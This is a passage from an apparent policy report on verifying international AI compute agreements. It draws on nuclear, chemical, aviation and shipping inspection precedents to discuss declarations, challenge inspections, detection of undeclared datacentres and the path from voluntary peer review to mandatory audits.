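Nuclear inspectors have faced a version of this problem at plants that make reactor fuel. Uranium arrives in cylinders, is processed as powder and pellets, and leaves as finished fuel. Much of it enters and leaves between inspectors' visits. An operator who had taken some uranium could use 24 hours' notice to falsify the accounts to match what was left.

The IAEA's solution is a mailbox it controls, either a container on the site or an email address. The operator typically submits a declaration there every day, listing the nuclear material it has received, processed or shipped. The IAEA says it often combines these declarations with short-notice random inspections.

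Suppose a plant declares on Monday that it has received 40 cylinders and finished 60 fuel assemblies. On Tuesday the agency announces a visit, and on Wednesday inspectors choose some of those items at random and measure them. The operator had to submit Monday's figures without knowing whether anyone would check that week, and it can no longer change them. Because inspectors might check any day's entry, the operator has a reason to make every entry accurate. The method works only if the items are still there, so the plant may have to hold them for a while before using or shipping them.

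The IAEA guide also lists ways to cheat on the accounts. An operator might leave out a delivery, so inspectors compare its records with the supplier's. It might also borrow material from another plant to fill a gap, so inspectors may visit several plants at the same time. Both tricks would work with AI accelerators. A company could send 1,000 chips to a secret site, then borrow 1,000 from another of its datacentres to hide the gap during an inspection. Simultaneous visits and serial number checks would each make that difficult.

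The operator might submit an hourly list of the jobs on each group of chips to a datacentre mailbox, with hashes of the code and weights. These cryptographic commitments, like those in the network-tap design, would make later changes to the record detectable without revealing its contents. On random visits, inspectors would check whether the machines were running the jobs listed in the latest entry. They would also pick earlier entries for the operator to rerun in the sealed auditing room.

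The second check makes the seven-hour breach much easier to detect. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a forbidden run that used every chip for seven hours would falsify 700,000 of them, or 0.08 percent. By the sampling formula used earlier for altered chips, re-running about 3,750 randomly chosen chip-hours, less than 0.001 percent of the site's work, would have a 95 percent chance of including a false one. Without the mailbox, inspectors would have needed about 3,750 visits for the same chance of detection.

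This assumes that the rerun exposes every false entry it touches and that the operator has kept the data. Storage could be expensive, and inspectors can check a single chip's share of a big job only with the data it exchanged with its neighbours. A chip that the operator declared idle has no work to rerun, so inspectors would have to check it against power readings. A mailbox also doesn't help at a site that the state never declared, because nobody there submits anything to it.

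### The chemical convention's challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed procedure for entering an undeclared site. *Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member state request an inspection of any place in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state takes part in that decision.

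*Part X* of the convention's Verification Annex, available on the same US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. The table shows the slowest timetable it allows for an undeclared site, assuming the inspectors land exactly 12 hours after the host learns the location.

| Hours since the host learned the location | Latest permitted step |
|---|---|
| 12 | Inspectors reach the country's point of entry |
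| 24 | The host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the boundary and begin to watch the exits |
| 120 | Inspectors get inside |

Most of the delay comes from negotiating the boundary of the inspection area. If the host rejects the boundary the accuser proposed, the two sides can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site. If they still disagree, the host's boundary applies. It must enclose the whole area the accuser asked for, so the host can delay the search but can't shrink it. At many declared plants there is less to negotiate, and inspectors could be inside about 39 hours after the notice.

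A five-day wait may be acceptable for chemical inspections. Inspectors can use the time to take air, soil and wastewater samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide around the boundary, and a weapons plant is difficult to clean without leaving traces. In a datacentre, the evidence could be gone in the first minute. The operator could even continue the violation during the wait. In 120 hours, 100,000 accelerators can perform 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 times the MIRI draft's cap.

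Two other rules would need rewriting for AI. Inspectors may check vehicles that leave the site, but not people or their private cars. This is reasonable for contraband as bulky as a tonne of nerve agent, but a person could carry a model's weights out on a drive in their pocket. The host may also protect secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and switching off displays, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. Computers are usually irrelevant to the inspection of a chemical plant, but they are the main object of suspicion in an AI inspection, so the host should have to leave them running and give inspectors at least the agreed logs.

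### Why no state has asked for one

No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, even though the United States has repeatedly accused Iran of violating it. The OPCW has also prepared for one, and announced in August 2001 that it had completed a trial in the United States.

Syria is the hardest case to explain. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, an American-led coalition carried out airstrikes in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets. Russia, Syria's ally, could not have stopped the request on its own.

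This is partly because states had less confrontational options. The OPCW's director-general can open an investigation into serious allegations of chemical weapons use, and a team can deploy in under 24 hours (International Peace Institute, 2017). During the Syrian war, the OPCW and the United Nations also created new investigations outside the challenge procedure, so no government had to make a formal accusation.

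The accuser also takes risks. It has to hand over "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because five days were enough to clean up, the accused state can say it has been cleared. The council then reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making it pay some of the costs. The accused state can also respond with its own inspection request.

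Routine visits don't have this problem because they require no accusation. They may come with almost as little warning. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024), for example, gets at least 24 hours' notice of inspections at plants that handle the most tightly controlled chemicals. Baker sees a similar pattern in nuclear inspection, where visits to suspect places are much more frequent under the Additional Protocol because the political bar is much lower. The unused challenge procedure may still have deterred somebody, but after almost thirty years a violator could reasonably assume that no one will invoke it.

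### North Korea's refusal in 1993

In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA in its first declaration that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the analysis indicated that the country had separated plutonium several times. American satellite images showed two nearby sites that looked like nuclear waste stores, one of them camouflaged. Waste from those stores might have revealed how much plutonium the country had really made.

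In February 1993, the agency asked North Korea for a special inspection of both sites. Scher and colleagues cite this as an example of an inspection request prompted by member states' intelligence. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme. In March it announced that it would leave the NPT, and in April the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme but put off the disputed visits for years, and they never took place. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

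The agency detected the discrepancy because North Korea had committed itself to a figure that the samples contradicted, which is the same principle as the mailbox. But the agency couldn't force its way in. It could only ask for access and report the refusal. By refusing, North Korea confirmed the suspicion for most governments, but it also kept the evidence and gained time. An AI agreement could set the penalty for refusal in advance, such as an immediate stop to chip exports, so that governments would not have to start negotiating one after inspectors had been turned away.

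### No-notice inspection in Iraq

Iraq is the main test of inspectors who could go almost anywhere without warning. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA did the nuclear work with UNSCOM's help. Iraq had just lost the war and was under sanctions, and the Council required it to give the inspectors unrestricted access.

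Surprise visits led to some of the most important early finds in Iraq. In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of a military base near Fallujah, but the team saw trucks leaving by another exit and photographed them while soldiers fired warning shots. The trucks were carrying calutrons, large machines that use magnets to enrich uranium, and Iraq soon admitted to an enrichment programme. In September, inspectors entered a building in Baghdad early in the morning and found documents on nuclear weapon design. Iraqi forces held them in the car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

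In each case, Iraq still had something it needed to move. The biological programme was much harder to find. Inspectors had visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, but the equipment could also make animal feed, and Iraq claimed that was its purpose. UNSCOM exposed the programme mainly by investigating imports, which included far more nutrients for growing bacteria than Iraq's hospitals could use. In July 1995, Iraq admitted to producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted that too in August, after a senior official defected, and many more documents emerged. For an AI inspectorate, this suggests that chip sales records and informants may reveal more than another visit to the datacentre.

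Iraq had long accused UNSCOM of spying. UNSCOM relied on governments for intelligence, equipment and most of its experts, who were on loan. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before the American and British bombing campaign that Scher and colleagues attribute to Iraq's non-compliance, and UNSCOM never returned.

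Its successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff, partly in response to the spying charge. Between November 2002 and March 2003, it made more than 700 inspections, nearly all without notice. It found a few empty chemical warheads and missiles that exceeded the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of the missiles. It found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. The inspectors left days before the American-led invasion, and the American search that followed found no stockpiles either.

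The inspectors' assessment of Iraq's weapons was largely right, but the governments that went to war hadn't accepted it. Even with unlimited access, inspectors can't prove that nothing is hidden, and UNMOVIC had less than four months. A datacentre inspectorate would have the same difficulty confirming that a country has no secret cluster, and a state that hasn't lost a war is unlikely to give it UNSCOM's powers.

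### Signs of an undeclared datacentre

Inspectors need to know a site's location for both surprise visits and challenge inspections, and satellite images might reveal it for a large undeclared datacentre. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what to look for in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less: a very large flat-roofed building, a substation with transformers, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with round fans. A similar building with only trucks around it is probably a warehouse. Images taken during construction can show where the racks will go.

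Analysts have tested remote observation on known sites. The research group Epoch AI used the visible cooling equipment at Colossus, AI company xAI's 200,000-chip datacentre in Memphis, to estimate its power at 200 to 500 megawatts. The published capacity was 300. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines there, although xAI's permits covered 15. In the United Arab Emirates, a company announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of a new datacentre were complete, but images showed that parts of the foundations were still missing.

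The Federation of American Scientists doubts that ordinary satellite images are good for finding unknown datacentres. The buildings may look too much like other industrial ones, and little changes on the outside once construction ends. Smaller datacentres can fit inside existing buildings, and some substations and chillers are indoors. Infrared satellites could look for waste heat, and one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, but the Federation leaves testing it on datacentres to future research.

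Power data can narrow the search. At 1.3 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s need about 13 megawatts, day and night. A grid operator would notice a supposed furniture warehouse using that much, though a smelter or a bitcoin mine could use a similar amount. A site with its own gas turbines would avoid the electricity meter, but it would still need a gas supply, and the turbines would be visible from above. Neither power data nor overhead images are enough alone. Inspectors would have a stronger case if both pointed to the same building and a chip distributor's records showed a missing delivery.

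Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate datacentres with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A hidden site with 1,000 chips might therefore be too small to find. It would pose little threat to a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ within a month.

### Article X of the MIRI draft

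MIRI's draft agreement combines these sources of suspicion with a right to inspect. Article X in the web version of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* asks states to share what their intelligence services learn and forbids them to hide anything from one another's satellites. A technician who has installed undeclared chips could be a better source than any image, and the article also protects whistleblowers. States may not punish them, contracts can't bar them from speaking out, and they and their families can claim asylum.

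A challenge inspection requires credible information and a vote of the Executive Council. The host has to open the site within 24 hours of the call. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave. This stops people from carrying data out on a drive in a pocket, which the chemical convention leaves possible, but data can still leave over a network cable. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

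The November 2025 version by Scher and colleagues keeps most of these terms but changes who decides.

| Question | Web version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an inspection? | A majority of the Executive Council | All of the Executive Council |
| Who can change the limit of 20? | A majority | All members |
| Who may search people leaving? | Officials of a party or of the international agency | Officials of a party |
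| Do the US and China also verify separately? | Not in this article | Yes, and they receive all the technical body's information |

The council in the November version would start with only the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Majority voting wouldn't change this until more members joined, because a majority of two members requires both. Each country could still verify separately using its own intelligence, which partly makes up for this but gives neither a right of entry.

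Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its most important rule. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, while theirs doesn't start until the council agrees. The draft also sets no deadline for the council's decision. A state that first uses the separate dispute procedure gives the other side 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain, which leaves ample time to delete files.

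The limit of 20 a year protects a host from harassment, but it also means challenge inspections can't replace a search. Inspecting Australia's 160 datacentres would take eight years at that rate. The rule on approving inspectors could also cause delay unless the two sides agreed on a list of names before any dispute. The draft provides for such lists.

### Inspections that start automatically

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a treaty organisation that could inspect a datacentre because of an unusual pattern of computing alone. Routine visits and requests from states would continue. The organisation would collect power-grid data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and any readings operators volunteer. The three argue that data should be able to trigger visits because, historically, states don't invoke challenge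 inspections when a great power backs the violator. The proposal came out of a two-day workshop at Uppsala University in April 2026 that used a dataset of arms control treaties.

Automatic triggers would remove some of the obstacles that kept states from using the chemical procedure. No government would have to make the accusation or reveal its intelligence, and a visit that found nothing would not embarrass anyone. But the host would still have to let inspectors in, and much of the data would come from its own grid and companies, so a state with something to hide could falsify the readings or stop supplying them.

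False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose the organisation checks 2,000 sites every day and its test wrongly flags an honest site once in 1,000 checks (the numbers are invented). That makes 730 false alarms a year. If the test also catches one real violation, about one alarm in 730 is genuine, and inspectors who have found nothing hundreds of times may not look very hard the next time. To reduce false alarms to 20 a year, the test could wrongly flag an honest site only once in 36,500 checks. No published method is known to be that accurate with AI workloads.

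An operator could also exploit the triggers. If it knew the threshold, it could keep a forbidden run just below that level. It could also set off false alarms on purpose, by switching thousands of chips on and off, until the inspectorate raised the threshold. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibrating the triggers to later work.

A staged response would reduce the burden of false alarms. After the first alarm, inspectors could require the operator to open its mailbox entries for the hours in question and rerun a sample of them, which would settle most cases at declared sites without a visit. Inspectors would travel only if the records were missing or didn't match. An undeclared building has no mailbox entries to check, so the first step there would have to be a visit to the substation.

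## From voluntary peer review to mandatory audits

Surprise inspections require the host's prior agreement, and no state has agreed to them for its datacentres. Many proposals for AI therefore begin with peer review, in which foreign experts visit at the host's invitation and give advice. In a mandatory audit, the host has to accept the visit, the auditors apply fixed criteria, and their findings have consequences.

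| | Peer review | Mandatory audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on the visit? | The host, which often chooses the subject too | The auditing body, on a schedule that covers every member |
| What standard applies? | Good practice, as the visiting experts see it | A published list of requirements, the same for everyone |
| Who sees the report? | The host, and others if it agrees | Usually the other members, sometimes the public |
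| What follows a bad result? | Recommendations | A plan of corrections with deadlines, and sometimes penalties |

Existing schemes often combine features of voluntary peer review and mandatory audits. The IAEA reviews nuclear power plant operations only by invitation, but it uses its own published safety standards and normally releases its report after 90 days unless the host objects.

### The argument for starting with invitations

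The case for beginning with peer review rests on four premises:

1. Voluntary reviews let an organisation work out its procedures while mistakes are still cheap.
2. They train the people who will later carry out audits.
3. Governments see how the reviewers behave and come to trust them.
4. Governments that trust the reviewers eventually accept compulsory audits.

Civil aviation, shipping, nuclear safety and the ban on biological weapons have all tried voluntary reviews. Of these, only aviation and shipping went on to compulsory audits.

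### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for aircraft, crews and airlines, but each state enforces them on its own industry. According to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, some states complained in 1995 that the agency could not ensure that all its members enforced the standards.

ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* records that voluntary assessments began the next year. Donor states paid for them. They covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operation and airworthiness, and only the assessed state saw the results. ICAO counts 67 assessments within two years. Warwick, who covered the agency's 1998 assembly for Flight International, gives a figure of 70, out of 85 requests.

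The assessments revealed weak safety oversight around the world. In November 1997, the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and recommended a compulsory programme. They reasoned that auditing every state, with funding from the regular budget, would subject all states to the same criteria and methods. The assembly agreed in autumn 1998 without a vote, less than two years after the first proposal. Warwick reports a budget of $5 million for three years, or about $27,000 for each of the 185 member states. Mandatory audits began on 1 January 1999.

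Every state had to sign the same agreement with ICAO, with no changes allowed. The auditors examine the government's laws, staff, licensing and supervision of the industry, but they don't audit the airlines themselves. ICAO summarises the result as a score:

effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A hypothetical state with satisfactory answers to 380 of 400 applicable questions would score 95 percent, even if all 20 failures were about inspecting aircraft. ICAO therefore needs a separate warning for urgent cases, the "significant safety concern". It applies when a state lets an operator keep its approval despite failing the minimum requirements, which creates an immediate risk. An AI audit would need a similar warning, because a national regulator could have excellent laws without ever having counted any chips.

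States must also answer ICAO's requests for information between audits. Failing to answer fully and on time can itself become a finding. By January 2025, the programme had covered 187 states, 97 percent of ICAO's members.

ICAO's 2006 audit manual gave states at least 12 months' notice of an audit, so its audits were not a surprise. The notice does little harm in aviation, because a government that spends the year hiring inspectors has done what the auditors wanted, but a datacentre operator could spend the year removing evidence.

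### The American penalty came first

The United States had already attached consequences to failure, so trust in ICAO's reviewers doesn't explain this history well. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, began planning its own assessments of foreign governments after a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* dates the program's formal start to August 1992, four years before ICAO's first voluntary assessment.

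An FAA team typically spends a week with a country's aviation authority and checks it against ICAO's standards. If the authority fails in any of eight areas, the country's airlines can't start new services to the United States or expand existing ones. The FAA has published the results since 1994.

By the time ICAO's members agreed to compulsory audits, airlines from a country with a weak regulator could already lose business in the American market. An ICAO audit at least applied the same test to every member, including the United States. This probably made compulsion easier to accept, although Assad Kotaite, then president of ICAO's council, gave Warwick a gentler explanation. He said states had the political will to follow the standards and lacked only information, money or suitable laws. He disliked sanctions because a boycott would not make a country's airspace safe.

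Publication added to the pressure, but it came in steps:

- During the voluntary assessments, only the assessed state saw its results.
- From 1999, every member state could read a summary.
- After the audits expanded in the mid-2000s, members could read the full report and the public a summary.
- From 2007, members saw unresolved significant safety concerns immediately, and in 2010 the assembly asked for a way to make them public.

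Accidents sped this up. By ICAO's preliminary count, 713 passengers died on scheduled flights in 2005, up from 203 the year before. Several crashes that killed Europeans led the European Union to create a list of banned airlines (Pierobon, 2016). The EU published it in March 2006, the same week ICAO's members agreed on public disclosure. Kotaite called the timing a coincidence, but FlightGlobal pointed out that both measures put pressure on negligent governments.

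Disclosure still required each state's consent. By the end of 2006, 87 of 189 states had consented (AeroSafety World, 2007). By mid-2008 all of them had, though some allowed only a one-page chart to be published (AeroSafety World, 2008). Once nearly half the states had consented, a government that refused would have looked as if it had something to hide.

ICAO still keeps its separate audits of airport and airline security confidential, because a published weakness could help an attacker. For the same reason, an AI inspectorate could publish whether a country has trained inspectors and a complete chip register, but would have to keep confidential how a company protects its model weights.

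### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets the rules for ships, took much longer. Nineteen states proposed an audit scheme in June 2002, according to a presentation by the IHO (2013), the international body for nautical charting. Members adopted the scheme's rules in 2005, and auditors visited 67 member states between September 2006 and December 2015 (IMO, *Historic background*).

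In 2009, three years after the voluntary scheme began, the members approved a timetable for making it compulsory. They then amended the main shipping treaties to legally require each party to help the auditors and act on their findings. The auditors tested the compulsory scheme's procedures during the last two years of voluntary audits, before the duty took effect in January 2016.

In shipping, port inspections also gave governments a reason to accept audits. Port authorities inspect foreign ships and can detain them. In 2011, the authorities that coordinate these checks in Europe and the North Atlantic under the Paris Memorandum introduced a "low-risk" category of ships, which would be inspected much less often. A ship could qualify only if its flag state had undergone an IMO audit. Governments could still refuse the audit, but their shipowners would then lose more time to inspections in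 port.

The results are less public than in aviation. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* explains that the organisation releases what the audited state authorises and shares the lessons in anonymous summaries. These summaries cover only eight audits completed between 2020 and 2022, presumably because the pandemic stopped travel. In August, twenty years after the first voluntary audit, IMO (2026) announced that the first compulsory cycle was complete, with 168 states audited.

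### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

The IAEA's compulsory inspections check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, but its reviews of reactor safety have always been voluntary. Since the early 1980s, its teams of experts have visited power plants at the invitation of governments, usually for about three weeks.

In June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed a much stronger system in which the agency would choose reactors at random and review one in ten worldwide over three years. With about 440 reactors in operation, that meant about 44 reviews. The United States, which had 104 reactors, could have expected about ten.

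The action plan that governments adopted in September encouraged each country with nuclear plants to invite at least one review within three years. The United States could therefore satisfy the plan with one review, at a plant of its choice. Some governments, including Germany's, had wanted firmer commitments, but others insisted that safety was a national responsibility.

By then the agency had almost thirty years of procedures, a large pool of experienced reviewers and long-standing relationships with its hosts. There had also been a widely televised disaster. The first three premises therefore held at least as well as they had in aviation, but the reviews did not become mandatory.

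The European Union is a partial exception. A 2014 law requires its members to organise a joint peer review of some aspect of nuclear safety at least every six years. These countries already had common nuclear legislation and a court to enforce it, which a worldwide AI body would lack.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspection body. Negotiators spent years on a verification agreement, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Belfield notes that American drug companies had lobbied against the agreement in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets, an objection AI companies could easily repeat.

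France proposed peer review in 2011 and held the first exercise in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg held one jointly, and other countries followed, including Germany and Morocco. Hosts decided whom to invite and what to show, so foreign experts saw laboratories and national controls but not any site that a host wanted to keep closed.

A review team that has visited only willing hosts doesn't know how its methods would work when somebody withholds a record or blocks a corridor. The exercises stayed voluntary, so the countries that others most suspected did not have to hold one.

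### What made the difference

| | Aviation | Shipping | Nuclear safety | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters that demanded a response | Fatal crashes | Sinkings and oil spills | Fukushima | None comparable |
| Cost of refusing or failing | Limits on flights abroad | More inspections in port | Very little | Very little |
| Publication | Extensive | Partial | The host can object | The host decides |
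| What reviewers examine | Government regulators | Government regulators | Individual plants | Laboratories and national controls |
| Years from first voluntary review to compulsion | 3 | 10 | Still voluntary | Still voluntary |

Fukushima shows that a disaster isn't enough to make international audits mandatory. Aviation and shipping do have mandatory audits, and the clearest difference is that aircraft and ships have to enter other countries, which can turn them away, whereas a reactor's owner needs no foreign permission to run it.

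Four cases can't prove that penalties caused the move to mandatory audits. The kind of site may also explain it, because aviation and shipping auditors examine government offices, which is easier for a host to accept than a team inside a power station or laboratory. If penalties were the cause, negotiators should look for one that would work for AI. If the kind of site was, they could get compulsory audits of national AI regulators and still fail to get inspectors into datacentres.

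Most states that accepted compulsory audits had never been through a voluntary one. Only 85 of ICAO's 185 members (46 percent) asked for a voluntary assessment, and the IMO's 67 volunteers were also a minority of its members. There is thus little support in these cases for the idea that states accept compulsory audits because they have learned to trust the reviewers. In aviation, voluntary assessments provided some of the evidence of a worldwide problem, which gave governments a reason to examine every state.

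The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is a useful comparison because it has no legal status. Officials from member countries evaluate one another, and the organisation lists countries that do badly. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the political scientist Julia Morse says the task force's recommendations have reached 200 economies and that it relies on governments and private firms to enforce them. Peer review can therefore work almost like a mandatory audit if banks and trading partners act on the results. Morse warns that this assumes they have a clear incentive to punish offenders.

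Datacentres stay in one place, like reactors, and contain trade secrets, like drug companies' laboratories. Judging by the pattern so far, they belong with the two failures. But most countries have to import AI accelerators, and AI companies want customers abroad, so other governments could make access to chips or markets depend on an audit.

Another reason to be careful with the aviation precedent is that Kotaite was describing governments that wanted safe airlines but lacked the means to supervise them. An AI inspectorate would also face governments that know the rules and intend to break them. An audit with a year's notice can help a government that lacks the means to comply, but it would do little to catch one that breaks the rules deliberately.

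### Staged plans for AI

Belfield sets out a five-phase route to an international AI agency. The route starts with national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and ends with trial inspections.

| Phase | What happens | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National institutes test the newest models | Under way, with developers' consent |
| 2 | The institutes form a network and share data and methods | The network exists and has run joint tests |
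| 3 | Governments agree common safeguards at the AI summits | No binding safeguards |
| 4 | An agency compares companies' conduct with the safeguards and tries out remote monitoring | Not started |
| 5 | Auditors visit large datacentres to check that nobody has tampered with the chips' monitoring features | Not started |

The step from the third phase to the fourth is harder than the table suggests. Institutes in the first two phases test what developers choose to give them, but the fourth phase requires someone to check whether a company is telling the truth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on companies' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to verify them.

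Belfield places the export penalty mentioned earlier in a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which has its own stages. Governments would first set up a register of advanced chips, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A record of each chip's successive owners would follow, with random audits of suppliers and datacentres, and then security features in the hardware. In the final stage, members would withhold advanced chips from states outside the agency.

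In aviation, the market penalty came before the voluntary reviews, whereas Belfield leaves the chip penalty until last. Introducing the chip penalty earlier would give states a reason to invite reviewers from the start. A mild version could copy the Paris Memorandum by granting faster export licences to countries that have completed a review.

Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The penalty would then work best on countries that want to import many chips but don't yet have strong AI rules, and he gives Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as examples. He argues that the agreement could still offer China a way to regain access to chips by proving compliance, whereas existing export controls simply cut it off.

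In an appendix, Scher and colleagues also give a staged plan for moving from present conditions to MIRI's full agreement. But under the agreement itself, inspection would run in the opposite order from aviation and shipping. Inspectors would be on site from the start, and visits would become less intrusive once secure monitoring hardware is available.

Whatever its technical merits, that order requires the most from states when they have the least experience of the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will for it, and expect that to change only when leaders become much more worried about superintelligence. In that case, years of trust-building might be neither possible nor necessary.

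In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues sort audits of AI companies into four assurance levels, based on how much confidence each gives. The first and lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular AI systems. The highest, described earlier, includes short-notice visits, and they judge it not yet feasible. They recommend the first level as a general baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

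The levels describe how thorough an audit is, not whether it is compulsory. A company could invite auditors to stay for months and see everything, while a law could require only a superficial check. ICAO's audits are compulsory but would give little protection against a determined cheat. Moving to surprise inspections of datacentres requires making audits both harder to refuse and harder to deceive, and negotiators could make progress on one without the other.

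### First steps in 2026

Joint testing is the most established of the first steps. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In exercises run since then by the international network of institutes, several countries have tested the same system and compared their methods. This builds procedures and skills, in line with the first two premises. However, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, the British institute works by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to demand a model.

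Anthropic went further in September 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could learn much more than visitors do. But a company that invites them can ask them to leave, and the pledges don't set a common standard or a penalty for a bad report. The arrangement is still peer review by the four questions at the start of this section.

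On 29 September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord that includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

Unlike the voluntary accord, an Illinois state law requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. The law could give auditors regular work and produce tested procedures, much as the voluntary stage did in shipping. But a state law has no force in other countries, and it can't give a foreign inspector the right to enter a datacentre.

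Little seems to have happened since the September promises. Gizmodo reported that President Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". But as of 7 October, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that its embedded evaluators have started work, and no signatory of the accord appears to have published an audit under it. The accord was only eight days old by then, so the delay is not yet evidence of bad faith. A better test of good faith will be whether the companies name their auditors, say what those auditors may see, and let them publish criticism.

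### Can voluntary review delay binding rules?

A government that wants to avoid compulsory audits can support voluntary ones and say it is already cooperating. Critics of the gradual approach also object that it is slow. If voluntary datacentre reviews began in 2027 and followed aviation's pace, compulsory audits would start in 2030, and the first round, including follow-up visits, would finish in 2035. At shipping's pace, those dates would be 2037 and 2047.

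There may not be that much time with AI. Scher and colleagues warn that, as time passes, it becomes more likely that chips will spread, supply-chain bottlenecks will loosen and AI systems will speed up AI research, all of which would make monitoring harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly warns that by the time secure monitoring features are widely used, chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few companies.

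Only some of the precedents support the objection. After Fukushima, governments replaced Amano's stronger proposal with a voluntary option, which let them agree on something without accepting random reviews. The binding agreement on biological weapons had collapsed a decade before France suggested peer review, so peer review can't have caused that failure. It could still have weakened the case for a new attempt, and some governments that wanted a binding agreement made that complaint. In aviation, the voluntary stage almost certainly led to mandatory audits sooner, because it showed how widespread the problem was.

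Starting with compulsory rules isn't always safer than starting with voluntary ones. In October 2023, an American executive order required developers to report large training runs, but a new administration revoked it in January 2025. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) took seven years to write its audits into treaties, but no single government can cancel them.

Negotiators could reduce the risk of delay by putting an end date in the first voluntary agreement. The IMO's members did something similar when they approved their timetable in 2009, with more than six years of voluntary audits still to come. An AI agreement could say that reviews become compulsory after three years unless three-quarters of the members vote to postpone them. The three-quarters threshold would copy the chemical convention's rule for stopping a challenge inspection. Governments that never intended to accept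 compulsory audits would probably object to the clause, so the others would learn of their opposition before spending three years on voluntary reviews.

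## Staffing an inspectorate

Inspectors under past arms control agreements have had three kinds of employer: the inspected state's rival, a body created by the treaty, and an agency that already existed. American officers who measured missiles at Soviet bases worked for the rival state. The Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW, which employs its own inspectors. The NPT gave its inspections to the IAEA, which had been founded eleven years before the treaty opened for signature.

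Who employs the inspectors affects who will believe their findings. A government trusts its own officers, but the host may think they are spies and other countries may call their report partisan. An international body's staff look more neutral, but governments have to rely on people they didn't pick. An existing agency can provide offices, payroll and legal immunities from the start, but its inspectors know about uranium or nerve agents and would have to learn about servers.

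### What past treaties chose

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 arrangements for checking compliance, from 31 agreements, by who does the checking. The work came out of an online workshop that Uppsala University organised in April 2026. The counts for multilateral agreements below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
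|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| An international institution | 3 (5%) | 18 (47%), of which 10 belong to a body the treaty created and 8 to an outside body |
| Total | 61 | 38 |

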